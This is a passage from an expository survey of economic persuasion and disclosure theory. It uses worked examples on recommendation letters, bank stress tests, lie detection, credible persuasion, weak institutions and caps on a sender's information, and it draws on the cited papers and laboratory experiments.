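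Suppose the employer has no test, and the effort of reading a letter lowers her payoff by *k*. If she doesn't read it, she rejects the candidate. The coin-toss letters are worth nothing to her, so she won't read them if *k* is positive. If the professor praises all 100 strong candidates and *n* weak ones out of 300, reading is worth (100 − *n*)/300 per candidate. The professor sets this equal to *k*, which gives *n* = 100 − 300*k*. At *k* = 0.1, the professor praises 70 weak candidates instead of 100 and gets a payoff of 0.567 instead of 0.667. The employer learns more than she does when *k* = 0, but the effort of reading cancels her whole gain. If *k* exceeds 1/3, even honest letters are not worth reading.

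The professor's letters therefore become more honest when tests are easier to run, but less honest when the letters are easier to read. Matysková and Montes report that in a related model by Dong Wei, the receiver's payoff does not consistently rise or fall as attention takes less effort. If she will read almost anything, the sender includes very little that is useful to her.

In *Persuasion with Rational Inattention*, Bloedel and Segal (2019) let the receiver choose which parts of a message to attend to. Her attention takes effort in proportion to how much it reduces her uncertainty. When sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender keeps messages simple so that the receiver concentrates on what matters and makes fewer mistakes. A sender with opposed interests sends detailed messages that exploit her inattention and lead her into mistakes that benefit the sender. So a message can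 contain more information while she takes in less of what she needs. Bloedel and Segal find that both kinds of sender provide extra information to attract her attention, and that even a well-meaning sender benefits from commitment because it would otherwise exaggerate.

### Upper censorship

The school's best report in Kolotilin and colleagues' earlier example used upper censorship, which reveals low states exactly and conceals the differences among high ones. Dall'Ara (2024), in *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver*, asks whether upper censorship remains optimal when the receiver must make an effort to see the message. Her effort determines the probability that she sees it. The sender doesn't know how burdensome effort is for her or how good her alternative to acting is.

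Dall'Ara shows that some upper censorship rule is still optimal if the probability density of the value of the receiver's alternative rises to a single peak and then falls. The sender also gains nothing by asking the receiver about her circumstances and tailoring the message to her answer. Kolotilin and colleagues had a similar result about tailored reports, and this extends it to cover receivers who may not pay attention.

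A small cost of attention makes the school reveal more. Dall'Ara proves this for the case where the school knows the cost of attention, that cost is proportional to effort, and the single-peaked distribution has no flat stretches. In the earlier example, a reading cost of 0.01 raises the school's threshold from 1/4 to about 0.264. At the old threshold, employers whose hiring costs are just below 5/8, the average ability of students above it, gain almost nothing from the report, so even a tiny reading cost makes them ignore it and reject everyone. Raising the threshold raises that average, so some of these employers start reading again.

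### Cheap talk with an informed receiver

In all these models the sender commits to its rule. Without commitment, the receiver's private knowledge can make the sender's messages less informative. This is a recurring finding in work on cheap talk with an informed receiver by Ying Chen, Ernest Lai, Junichiro Ishida and Takashi Shimizu, and Inés Moreno de Barreda.

An example that is not from their papers shows one way this happens. A strong candidate is worth a salary of 1 and a weak one is worth 0, and the two are equally common. The employer sets the salary equal to her estimate of the candidate's worth. The professor judges candidates correctly 80 percent of the time and wants every salary to be 0.25 above the candidate's worth. Each has a loss equal to the square of the difference between the actual salary and the salary they want.

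Suppose the employer does no interviews and believes the letters. Praise then leads to a salary of 0.8, and criticism to 0.2. The professor would like a candidate he or she thinks is weak to get 0.45. An honest letter leaves the salary 0.25 too low, while false praise makes it 0.35 too high, so the professor is honest. In general, the professor gains from false praise only if it raises the salary by less than twice the professor's bias.

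If the employer also holds a private interview that is right 75 percent of the time, the letter has less effect on the salary because she relies on both. Praise raises the salary from 0.43 to 0.92 after a good interview and from 0.08 to 0.57 after a bad one. Both increases are 0.49, which is less than twice 0.25. The professor now prefers to praise everyone, so the employer learns nothing from the letters.

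| Accuracy of the interview | Largest bias at which the professor is honest | Employer's mean squared error, interview only | Employer's mean squared error, interview and letters (bias 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| 0.6 | 0.292 | 0.240 | 0.156 |
| 0.7 | 0.267 | 0.210 | 0.143 |
| 0.75 | 0.247 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.8 | 0.221 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.9 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

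A weak interview adds to the information an employer gets from the professor's letters. But once the interview is right more than about 74.5 percent of the time, the professor stops telling her anything, and her error jumps. At 75 percent, she is worse informed than an employer with no interview. The interview has to be right more than 80 percent of the time to make up for the information she no longer gets from the letters.

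### Disclosure that unravels in reverse

Senders who can prove what they say may also stay silent when the receiver has another source. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) studies a bank that knows what its assets are worth and can prove it at a cost smaller than the damage from a run. After the bank decides whether to do so, investors see an outside signal, such as a regulator's stress test result, and withdraw their money if the expected value of the assets is too low. Without an outside signal, every bank worth funding proves its value, since investors would take its silence as a sign of weakness.

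An outside signal can reverse this process, beginning with the best banks. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 banks are weak and worth 0, 300 are sound and worth 6, and 300 are excellent and worth 10. Investors stay only if they expect a value of at least 5. The average is 4.8, so without more information they would run. Avoiding a run is worth 1 to a bank, and proof costs 0.2. The stress test gives an A to 81 percent of excellent banks and a B to the rest. No other bank can get an A, but 85 percent of sound banks and 10 percent of weak ones get a B. The remaining sound and weak banks get a C.

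Suppose investors expect every sound and excellent bank to provide proof, and so treat a silent bank without an A as weak. An excellent bank that stays silent avoids a run with probability 0.81, which is more than the 0.8 it would get by paying for proof, so all 300 excellent banks stay silent. The silent banks with a B now include 57 excellent ones and 40 weak ones. Their average value is 5.9, so investors stay with them. This makes silence attractive to sound banks too, because 85 percent of them get a B, and in the end no bank provides proof.

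Investors now fund 40 weak banks and run on 45 sound ones. If the test had given an A to only 79 percent of excellent banks, instead of 81 percent, there would have been an equilibrium in which all 600 good banks proved their value and investors made no mistakes. Silence by every bank is also an equilibrium at 79 percent, but at 81 percent it is the only one. If an investor's payoff is the value of a funded bank minus 5, the average per bank falls from 1.80 when the good banks prove their value to about 1.56 under the 81 percent test, even though that test is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

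Quigley and Walther call this feedback "reverse unraveling". They show that under natural regularity conditions, gradual improvements in the outside signal must at some point cause a sudden drop in disclosure. A more informative outside signal can leave the receiver worse informed overall, again in Blackwell's sense.

If banks could wait for their test results before deciding whether to disclose, the excellent banks that missed an A and the sound banks with a C could still prove their value whenever silence would mean a run. Quigley and Walther justify assuming that banks can't wait by arguing that investors react quickly to a failed test, while a bank needs time to prepare and audit evidence. Which firms disclose also depends on the shape of the sender's payoff. If it flattens out at high perceived quality, as for a firm financed by debt, the best firms lose little by waiting for the outside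 signal. If it gets steeper, as for a firm financed by equity, the best firms are the ones that disclose.

Less disclosure isn't always bad for society. Quigley and Walther argue that the silence of strong banks protects weak ones from runs in a banking crisis. In the published version of their paper, *Inside and Outside Information* (2024), they conclude that a regulator should aim for "public speech and private silence". The investors in the example are still worse off.

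### Where outside information displaces disclosure

There is some empirical evidence of displacement. *When Public Signals Backfire* reports a laboratory experiment in which receivers saw a public signal correlated with what the sender knew. Senders disclosed less often when the signal was more favourable, and receivers who heard nothing from the sender moved their guesses towards the signal. In the paper's model, which assumes that receivers are partly naive about silence, the public signal can leave them less informed than they would be without it, and the loss is greatest when the correlation is intermediate. *When You Talk, I Remain Silent*, a field study by Breuer, Hombach and Mueller, finds that unregulated firms disclose less when regulated firms have to publish information. The reduction is larger where the regulated firms' reports reveal more about the unregulated firms.

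Outside information can also increase disclosure. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) shows that public information can lead a manager to disclose more to investors who have private information. In *The Effect of Exogenous Information on Voluntary Disclosure and Market Quality* (2020), coverage by analysts can reduce or increase what a firm discloses, depending on the kind of information analysts tend to discover.

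In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) attribute part of the difference to which act is costly for the sender. They show, roughly, that when two people hold different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other towards his own view. A sender with good news therefore expects outside evidence to persuade the receiver anyway, so he has less reason to bear the cost of proving it. A sender with bad news expects the same evidence to expose it, so he has less reason to bear the cost of hiding it. Under some conditions, better outside information can therefore make the receiver worse off when disclosure is costly, but they find no such harm when concealment or falsification is costly.

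## What if the receiver can check the message or the rule behind it, but not the state?

Suppose the employer learns about candidates only from the professor's letters. She may still be able to check the letters or the professor's rule for writing them. A fact-checker may tell her that a letter is false, or the university may publish how many students the professor praises. She may know that the professor has seen a candidate's exam results, or a friend at another firm may show her the letter the professor sent there. These checks don't all weaken the professor. A weak fact-checker changes nobody's payoff, and letting the employer see part of the rule helps the professor, because otherwise she would have no reason to believe the letters.

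### Catching lies

A message can be a lie only if it has a literal meaning. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), every message names a state, and it is a lie if it names the wrong one. The receiver detects each lie with probability *d* and never mistakes a true message for a lie. The sender knows *d* when it commits to its scheme, and being caught affects the sender only by changing the receiver's belief.

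The figures below apply their formulas to the letter example. Every letter now describes a candidate as strong or weak. With no detector, the professor praises 100 strong and 100 weak candidates out of 300, as before. If the employer catches one lie in five and the professor changes nothing, the employer rejects 20 of the weak candidates she sees praised, leaving 100 strong and 80 weak. She would then strictly prefer to hire those who remain, so the professor can falsely praise more weak candidates. If the professor praises 125 weak candidates, the employer catches 25 and again hires 200 people, half of them weak.

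In general, the professor writes 100/(1 − *d*) false letters, of which 100 go undetected. The employer catches more lies as *d* rises, but her payoff stays at zero. This continues until *d* = 1/2, where the professor praises everybody and the employer catches half of the lies.

| Detection probability, *d* | Weak candidates praised, out of 200 | Strong candidates praised, out of 100 | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
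|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 133 | 100 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 190 | 76 | 0.619 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 188 | 38 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 0.9 | 192 | 19 | 0.424 | 0.242 |

When *d* is above 1/2, the professor starts to call some strong candidates weak. At *d* = 0.8, a professor who praised everyone would get 140 people hired: the 100 strong candidates and the 40 weak ones whose letters survived. The employer would clearly prefer to hire this group, so the professor can afford to move some strong candidates out of it by calling them weak. The employer catches most of these lies and hires those candidates. The professor can mix the few whose letters go undetected with an equal number of weak candidates truthfully called weak, since no detector can flag a true letter. The employer is willing to hire from this mixed group, which raises the total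 to 150.

If a detector revealed the state with probability *d*, whatever the letter said, the professor's payoff would be 2/3 − *d*/3, so any *d* above 0 would lower it. At *d* = 1/2 the payoff would be 0.5, while a lie detector would still leave it at 2/3.

The professor can also get around the detector by being vague. Suppose a letter may say "strong or weak", which is never false. The professor writes this about every strong candidate and half of the weak ones, and calls the others weak. Every letter is true, so the professor gets 2/3 even if the employer catches every lie. Min and Ederer show that a third state also makes lie detection useless, however accurate it is. If some candidates are average, the professor can call strong candidates and some of the weak ones "average". This is a lie about all of them, so catching it doesn't tell the employer which ones are strong.

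The detector's errors hurt the professor without necessarily helping the employer. If the detector also flags 5 percent of true letters, the employer hires 190 people instead of 200. This assumes it catches lies often enough that a flag is still bad news, but not so often that the professor runs out of weak candidates to praise. Half of those hired are still weak, so the employer's payoff is still zero.

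Min and Ederer connect their result to a study by Nyhan and colleagues, who found that fact-checks had minimal effects on how people judged candidates or voted. Their model could explain this, but the finding would be the same if voters cared little about a false claim. Their result also depends on the sender's commitment. According to Min and Ederer, Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas found that detection does reduce lying in cheap talk, where the sender cannot commit. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), the receiver can pay to inspect a claim. In her best equilibrium, senders with the highest states make precise, true claims, those with the lowest states copy them, and she inspects such claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague claim that she never inspects. She gains more from checking the claim than from verifying the state, because it gives senders with middling and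 high states a reason to be truthful.

### Seeing only how many letters contain praise

An employer rarely sees how a professor decides which candidates to praise, but she may be able to count the letters of praise. In Lin and Liu (2022), *Credible Persuasion*, the sender announces a scheme and can secretly replace it with any other that keeps the overall frequency of each message the same. A professor who has announced praise for two thirds of the candidates therefore can't praise everyone, but can still change who gets the praise. A scheme is credible if no such replacement would make the sender better off, given how the receiver reacts to each message.

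In Lin and Liu's first example, a used-car seller knows the quality of each car. Of 100 cars, 30 are good. The buyer wants only good ones and has the same payoffs as the employer. The seller gets 2 from selling any car, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With commitment, the seller would pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, and the buyer would buy all 60. But the seller could secretly fail the 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. The buyer would still see 60 passes and 40 fails, so the seller would still sell 60 cars but keep the good ones, gaining 30.

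The seller cannot persuade the buyer in this example. If some message led to a sale, at least half of the cars given that message would have to be good. Since only 30 percent of all cars are good, some other message would have to go to mostly bad cars, which the buyer would refuse. The seller could then swap good cars that got the first message for bad cars that got the second. The buyer foresees this and buys nothing.

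A school that gets 2 for placing a good student and 1 for placing a bad one has the opposite incentive. Any undetectable change would replace good students who would have been hired with an equal number of bad ones, and each swap would lower the school's payoff by 1. Its best scheme under commitment is therefore credible. Credibility in these examples depends on whether sender and receiver both gain more from the action when the state is better. The car buyer gains more when the car is good, but the seller gains less. With more than two states, a sender may also profit from a longer chain of exchanges, so Lin and Liu require that no cyclical reassignment of actions to states raises the sender's total payoff.

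The professor in the letter example gets 1 for every hire, strong or weak, so swapping two candidates' letters does not change the professor's payoff. Lin and Liu show that every scheme is credible for a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state. The professor therefore still gets the full 2/3 when the employer sees only the share of candidates praised. If she saw nothing about the rule, the game would be cheap talk and both would get 0. Being able to count the letters lets the employer believe the praise, because it stops the professor from praising everyone.

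But this result is fragile because it depends on the professor's indifference. Suppose the professor slightly prefers to keep strong students as research assistants, and gains a small amount δ whenever a strong candidate isn't hired. The professor then gains δ each time a weak candidate is hired in place of a strong one. The used-car argument applies no matter how small δ is, and nobody gets hired.

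### When someone can override the rule

In Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, the receiver sees the announced rule but does not know whether it produced her message. With probability χ, the message follows the rule. Otherwise, the sender sees the state and sends whatever message it likes.

In their example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and asks the central bank for a report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm can make a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0). A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and −1 in a bad one, a small investment earns 3/4 or −1/4, and not investing earns 0. The firm invests 2 if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it thinks the probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, and 0 if it thinks the probability is below 1/4.

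If the bank is fully independent (χ = 1), the leader commissions a report that is right three times in four. The firm invests 2 after a favourable report, which raises its belief to 3/4, and still invests 1 after an unfavourable report, which lowers its belief to 1/4. Average investment is 1.5. The firm earns 1/4 on average, the same as it would with no report.

Now suppose χ = 2/3. If the firm reacted to the same report as before, the leader would release a favourable version whenever possible. A favourable report would come out with probability 5/6 in a good economy and 1/2 in a bad one, so the firm's belief that the economy is good would be only 5/8, too low for a large investment. The leader can raise that belief to 3/4 by commissioning a fully accurate report, because the firm then sees a favourable report whenever the economy is good and only one time in three when it is bad. The firm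 invests 2 after a favourable report and nothing after an unfavourable one. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

The firm gains because the leader has to make up for the bank's weakness with a more honest official report. Under full independence, the leader could keep even bad news mild enough that the firm still made a small investment, but that no longer works. But if χ falls slightly below 2/3, even a fully accurate report can't bring the firm's belief to 3/4. The leader then does best by giving no information, average investment drops from 4/3 to 1, and the firm's profit returns to 1/4. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the sender can benefit from persuasion, a sudden drop like this occurs for some prior and some level of reliability, though rarely at χ = 1.

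The employer in the letter example gains nothing from a less reliable professor. The professor praises everyone when the rule doesn't bind, so the rule has to be stricter to keep the total at 100 undeserved letters. At χ = 1/2 the rule must be completely honest. As long as χ is at least 1/2, the professor still gets 2/3 and the employer 0. Below 1/2, the employer hires nobody. She doesn't gain because, under full commitment, she is already certain that every candidate she rejects is weak, so the professor has no mildly bad message to stop using.

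Better lie detection can even hurt an employer who deals with an unreliable professor. Suppose the professor's rule binds only one time in three. By Min and Ederer's results, if the employer catches a share *d* of lies below 1/4, praise she hasn't caught as a lie never persuades her to hire. The professor then does best to call every strong candidate weak and hope to be caught, since she hires anyone she knows to be strong. The employer's payoff is *d*/3, which rises toward 0.083 as *d* approaches 1/4. Once *d* reaches 1/4, praise can persuade her again, so the professor returns to it, and her payoff falls to zero and stays there until *d* passes 1/2.

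### What evidence the sender holds

Verifiable disclosure protects the receiver in a different way. Suppose candidates have abilities from 1 to 10, all equally common, and the employer pays each candidate a salary equal to the ability she expects. The professor can prove any candidate's ability or say nothing, and wants every salary to be as high as possible.

If the professor never proved anything, every salary would be 5.5, so the professor does better by proving the abilities from 6 to 10. The remaining candidates then average 3, so the professor also proves the 4s and 5s. That leaves an average of 2, so the professor proves the 3s, and then an average of 1.5, so the professor proves the 2s. Only the candidates with ability 1 are left, and the employer correctly takes silence to mean 1. By this unravelling argument, due to Grossman and Milgrom, the employer learns every candidate's ability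 even though the professor doesn't have to prove anything.

She has to know that the professor could have proved the candidate's ability. In 1985, Ronald Dye studied a sender who sometimes has no evidence and cannot prove that it has none. Suppose ability is uniform between 0 and 1, and the professor has proof about a candidate with probability *h*. The professor discloses abilities above some level *x* and hides the rest. At the cutoff, disclosure and silence must lead to the same salary, so *x* must equal the average ability of all the candidates about whom the professor is silent:

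*x* = [(1 − *h*) · 1/2 + *h* · *x* · *x*/2] / [(1 − *h*) + *h* · *x*].

The cutoff is *x* = √(1 − *h*) / (1 + √(1 − *h*)). If the professor has proof about three candidates in four, the cutoff is 1/3. Even if proof is missing for only one candidate in a hundred, the professor can hide all abilities below 1/11, because a candidate presented without proof might be one for whom the professor has none.

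It would therefore help the employer to know which candidates the professor has proof about, even if she couldn't see what the proof shows. Take the better pool from earlier, where 180 of 300 candidates are strong, and suppose the professor has proof about one third of the strong candidates and one third of the weak ones. The professor shows the 60 proofs of strength and stays silent about everyone else. The silent group contains 120 strong and 120 weak candidates, so the employer hires them too, and her payoff is 0.20. If she could see which candidates the professor has proof about, silence about any of them would reveal that the candidate was weak. She would reject the 40 weak candidates in that group, which would raise her payoff to 0.33 and lower the professor's from 1 to 0.87.

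### Investigating in secret

The professor may also decide how much to find out about a candidate. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender chooses an investigation that the receiver can't observe and then sends a message. Some messages require proof. For example, a certificate might be available only to a sender who believes the state is good with probability at least 1/2.

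Escudé's example has a prior of 0.25. The sender gets 3 if the receiver's belief is at least 0.8, 1 if it is between 0.4 and 0.8, and 0 below that. If the investigation were public, the sender would design it to move the belief to either 0 or 0.8. The belief would reach 0.8 with probability 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125, for an expected payoff of about 0.94.

This fails if the investigation is secret and the only certificate requires a belief of at least 0.5. Suppose the receiver took the certificate to mean a belief of 0.8. The sender could then choose a sloppier investigation that leads to a belief of 0 or 0.5, and the certificate would be available half of the time without the receiver noticing the change. She must therefore take the certificate to mean 0.5, the lowest belief that allows it. The sender conducts the sloppier investigation and gets a payoff of 1/2.

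Escudé shows that the receiver is this sceptical in every equilibrium in which the sender's messages affect its payoff, as long as the sender never loses when the receiver's belief is higher. The receiver also learns everything the sender has found out, so the harm to her comes from the sender finding out less. A stricter certificate can help both parties. If the sender can also obtain one that requires a belief of 0.9, it investigates until its belief reaches 0 or 0.9 and gets 0.83. If instead only complete certainty can be proved, it learns and reveals the state and gets 0.75. Both the sender and the receiver do better than with the certificate at 1/2.

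More generally, Escudé finds that additional proof helps a sender who can already prove news better than the prior. This means that some message, even when read as sceptically as possible, gives the sender a higher payoff than saying nothing while the receiver holds the prior. A sender without such a message may be hurt by gaining new ways to prove things, because the receiver then stops believing that the sender knows nothing. In the letter example, a certificate that a candidate is at least as likely to be strong as weak is enough to give the professor the full 2/3, even though the employer never sees the investigation. The employer hires at that belief, so the professor has no wish to promise more.

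### Letters meant for someone else

A sender with several receivers can tell each of them something different. Suppose two employers can each make offers to any of the 300 candidates, and the professor wants every candidate to get at least one. The professor praises all the strong candidates to both employers, but praises half of the weak candidates to one employer and the other half to the other. Each employer then sees praise for 100 strong and 100 weak candidates and makes an offer to all 200. Every candidate gets an offer, so the professor's payoff is 1. If both employers had to read the same letters, the payoff would be 2/3.

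This scheme fails if the employers compare letters, because strong candidates are praised in both letters and weak ones in only one. A professor who expects them to compare has to go back to the common letters.

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, measure how much a sender loses by preparing for such leaks. There are two states and *n* receivers, each of whom either acts or doesn't. The sender wants a scheme under which everyone advised to act still does so after seeing any *k* messages sent to others. They compare the sender's best payoff under such a scheme with the best payoff when all messages stay private.

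The worst-case ratio depends on how much each additional receiver is worth to the sender. If each one adds less than the last, as with the two employers, the sender's payoff may be lower by a factor of about *k*. If each one adds more than the last, as when a project needs many backers to succeed, the factor is about 2^*k*, capped at *n*. These bounds hold up to constant factors. In some problems of the second kind, then, on the order of log *n* leaks per person reduce the sender's payoff to what it could get with public messages. For a thousand receivers, that is roughly ten leaks per person.

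These losses are for the worst possible problem, with the most damaging leaks. Haghtalab and colleagues show that the loss stays within a constant factor, however large *k* is, if *k* random receivers all leak their messages to one other random receiver. In this result, the sender only maximises its average payoff and no longer requires its advice to survive every leak.

### What people do in the laboratory

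Most of these results assume that people can work out what a message means under a given rule. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tests this assumption using a game with the same structure as the letter example. The details and figures here come from the 2019 working paper. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, and the receiver earns $2 if she guesses correctly.

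The sender first chose a rule for sending messages, and the receiver saw it. With probability ρ the message came from that rule, and otherwise it came from a second choice that the sender made privately after seeing the ball. The experimenters set ρ to 0.2, 0.8 or 1. In half of the treatments the sender could say "red" or "blue" whatever the ball's colour, and in the other half the sender could name only the true colour. The sender could always send a neutral message instead. The 384 subjects were New York University undergraduates, mostly in sessions of about 16. They played 25 rounds with changing partners, and the analysis uses the last ten.

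The table shows the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian receiver would have made from the senders' messages. A correlation of 1 means she would have learned the colour, and 0 means the messages were useless to her.

| Sender's messages | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must be true, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Must be true, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
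| May be false, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| May be false, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

As predicted, commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they could not. At ρ = 0.8, senders who could lie announced rules with a correlation of 0.43, but the messages they chose after seeing the ball had a correlation of only 0.02. Receivers seem to have expected this drop. When red was the better guess based on the announced rule alone, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often at ρ = 1 than at ρ = 0.2.

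The sizes of the effects fit the theory less well. At ρ = 1, whether senders are allowed to lie should make no difference, because a sender who can't lie can pool the states equally well with a neutral message. But the correlation was more than twice as high when senders could not lie. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this gap to "commitment blindness", meaning that some senders behaved as if their rule would not bind. Such senders reveal everything when messages must be true and nothing useful when they may be false. A statistical model that includes them reproduces a considerable part of the gap.

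The measure may explain part of the shortfall among senders who could lie. It counts a rule as completely uninformative if the rule brings the receiver's belief that the ball is red to just below 1/2, because a Bayesian receiver would still guess blue. Fréchette and colleagues also compared the average belief when the ball was red with the average when it was blue. At ρ = 1, the predicted difference was 0.25 for both groups of senders. The actual difference was 0.30 for those who could lie and 0.69 for those who had to be truthful, so the truthful group was more honest than predicted on either measure. This suggests that a ban on false statements protects receivers even where the theory predicts it will make no difference.

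Unravelling depends on receivers treating silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which a sender with private information could either report it truthfully or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trust withheld more. An earlier version of the paper reports that senders disclosed less often than the equilibrium predicts.

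A little too much trust in silence is enough to stop the unravelling. In the example with abilities from 1 to 10, suppose the employer takes silence to mean 3 instead of 1. The professor then stays silent about the 1s and 2s, whose average is 1.5, and the employer overpays them by 1.5 on average. Fréchette and colleagues found that receivers neither especially trusted nor distrusted the neutral message, and reacted to it much as they did to the word "red" when both implied the same belief. Their results may differ from those of Jin and colleagues because their receivers could read the sender's rule on the screen, while Jin and colleagues' receivers had to infer it from the sender's incentives.

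Both experiments varied the sender's situation or the feedback, and neither gave receivers their own source of information about the state. The public-signal experiment in the previous section did, but its senders could only disclose or stay silent. No published experiment seems to vary the accuracy of a receiver's own test when the sender commits to a scheme, so the predicted effects of known and private tests in that setting have not been tested on people.

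## Does it help the receiver to limit what the sender knows?

An employer who runs her own test learns more about the student, which narrows the professor's informational advantage. A university could also narrow it by keeping exam results from the professor, much as privacy rules narrow an online shop's advantage by stopping it from tracking its customers. Limiting what the sender knows sometimes helps the receiver, but it never helps an employer if the professor wants every student hired.

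### Capping the sender's information

*Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) adds a designer, such as a regulator, who first caps the sender's information by choosing the most informative signal the sender may use. The sender can then use that signal or any noisier version of it. The receiver has two actions and learns only from the sender.

Ichihashi's first example has three equally likely states, which can be restated as types of job candidate. Of 300 candidates, 100 are strong, 100 are average and 100 are hopeless. The employer gains 1 from a strong hire and loses 1 from any other. The professor gains 1 when the employer hires a strong or average candidate and loses 1 when the employer hires a hopeless one. With no limit on what the professor knows, she recommends everyone except the hopeless candidates. The employer is just willing to hire all 200 because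 her gains and losses cancel. Per candidate, the employer gets an average of 0 and the professor gets 2/3.

Now suppose the professor can find out only whether a candidate is strong. The professor would still like to recommend some average candidates too, but can no longer tell them from the hopeless ones. Any extra candidates would include as many hopeless as average ones, so adding them gains the professor nothing. The professor therefore recommends only the 100 strong candidates, and both parties get 1/3.

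Ichihashi shows that this cap is the best one for the employer. He also shows that when the receiver has two actions and some cap can help her, the best cap is the signal she would choose if she and the sender swapped roles. In this example, the employer would decide what the professor learns, and the professor would decide whom to hire. With no information, the professor would hire everyone, for an average payoff of 1/3. The employer would do best to reveal only who is strong, and the professor would then be willing to hire just those candidates.

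The proof uses the fact that, with two actions, a party is willing to follow a scheme's recommendations exactly when its average payoff from doing so is at least what it would get by always taking its best single action. If a cap leaves the receiver with strictly more than that, she would keep following the recommendations even if the sender changed a few of them. The sender would then sometimes replace a recommendation it disagreed with. It will therefore keep using a scheme that makes her strictly better off only if it would also follow the recommendations itself. Finding the best such scheme for the receiver is the same problem as persuading the sender.

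### How precise the cap has to be

In another of Ichihashi's examples, the seller cares somewhat about its customers, perhaps because of its reputation. A product's value to a consumer, net of its price, is uniformly distributed between −3 and 2. The seller gets 2 from a sale plus whatever the consumer gains or loses. With no limit on what it knows, the seller recommends the product whenever the net value is above −2. On average, the consumer gets 0 and the seller gets 1.6.

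The best limit on the seller's information lets the seller learn only whether the net value is above −1. The consumer then gets 0.3 and the seller gets 1.5. When the net value is below −1, a consumer who buys would lose 2 on average. This loss cancels the seller's gain of 2 from the sale, so the seller has no reason to mislead the consumer.

In the example, a cutoff at 0 tells the seller only whether the product is worth buying, and the consumer's average payoff falls back to 0. A sale to a consumer who values the product below 0 is then worth 0.5 on average to the seller, so it recommends the product to four ninths of those consumers. The consumer's average payoff also falls to 0 at any cutoff even slightly above −1, while a cutoff of −1.1 still gives her about 0.28. A regulator that is unsure how much the seller cares about its customers should therefore err toward a lower cutoff.

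Ichihashi concludes that privacy rules help consumers if they let sellers collect just enough information to make accurate recommendations. This standard is hard to meet because the right amount of information depends on the seller's motives as well as the product.

### Why no cap helps in the letter example

In the original letter example, the professor gains from every hire. If some cap on what the professor knows left the employer strictly better off from hiring the recommended candidates, the professor could also recommend some of the others at random until the employer was indifferent. This requires no extra information about the candidates, so the employer's payoff is 0 under any cap. Ichihashi proves that no cap changes the receiver's payoff when the sender prefers the same action in every state.

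Suppose the professor's only information is a test that is 80% accurate. Out of 300 candidates, 80 strong and 40 weak ones pass. If the professor recommended only these, the employer would have a net gain of 40. But the professor also recommends two sevenths of those who failed, about 6 strong and 46 weak candidates. The employer then hires about 171 people, half of them weak, and her net gain is zero.

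The table compares this with the earlier case in which the employer has the test and the professor sees both the result and who is strong. The figures for the capped professor come from applying Ichihashi's argument to the letter example.

| Accuracy of the test | Professor's payoff, professor has only the test | Employer's payoff, professor has only the test | Professor's payoff, employer has the test | Employer's payoff, employer has the test |
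|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.485 | 0 | 0.633 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 | 0.571 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.133 |
| 0.9 | 0.627 | 0 | 0.433 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The professor has no informational advantage over the employer if the professor knows nothing or if the employer knows everything. The employer gets 0 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so the size of the advantage doesn't determine how well the employer does.

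An employer with her own test can judge the candidates who passed separately from those who failed. A cap on what the professor knows gives her no new way to tell candidates apart. It only removes some of the professor's possible schemes, and the best remaining one still leaves the employer indifferent. The cap also wastes information. With a test of accuracy 0.8, the professor can no longer get 14 of the 100 strong candidates hired, and the employer gets no one she prefers in their place.

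Ichihashi also shows that a cap cannot help the receiver, however many actions she has, if there are only two states and the sender's best scheme is unique. In that case, any scheme the sender would be willing to use under a cap is less informative than the one it would use without a cap.

With three actions, reversing the roles no longer reliably identifies the best cap. Ichihashi's counterexample has two equally likely states and a middle action that gives both parties 1 in either state. In the first state, both prefer another action that gives each of them 2. In the second, the sender prefers the middle action, but the receiver prefers a third action that gives her 2 and the sender −2. If the sender made the decision, the receiver would reveal the state and both would average 1.5. But when the receiver decides, learning the state leads her to take the third action in the second state.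 The sender would then average 0, so it prefers to reveal nothing and get 1.

### Experts who choose what to show

A cap limits what the messages can depend on. The sender may also know something before it chooses its scheme. For example, a drug company may have animal data before it designs a clinical trial. The receiver sees the trial's design, unlike in the earlier case of secret investigation, and may infer from it what the company already knew.

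Alonso and Câmara (2017, journal version 2018), in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts*, prove that a sender who can choose an experiment that fully reveals the state never gains from seeing a private signal before choosing the experiment. An uninformed sender could commit to an experiment that reproduces both the signal and the choice an informed sender would have made after seeing it.

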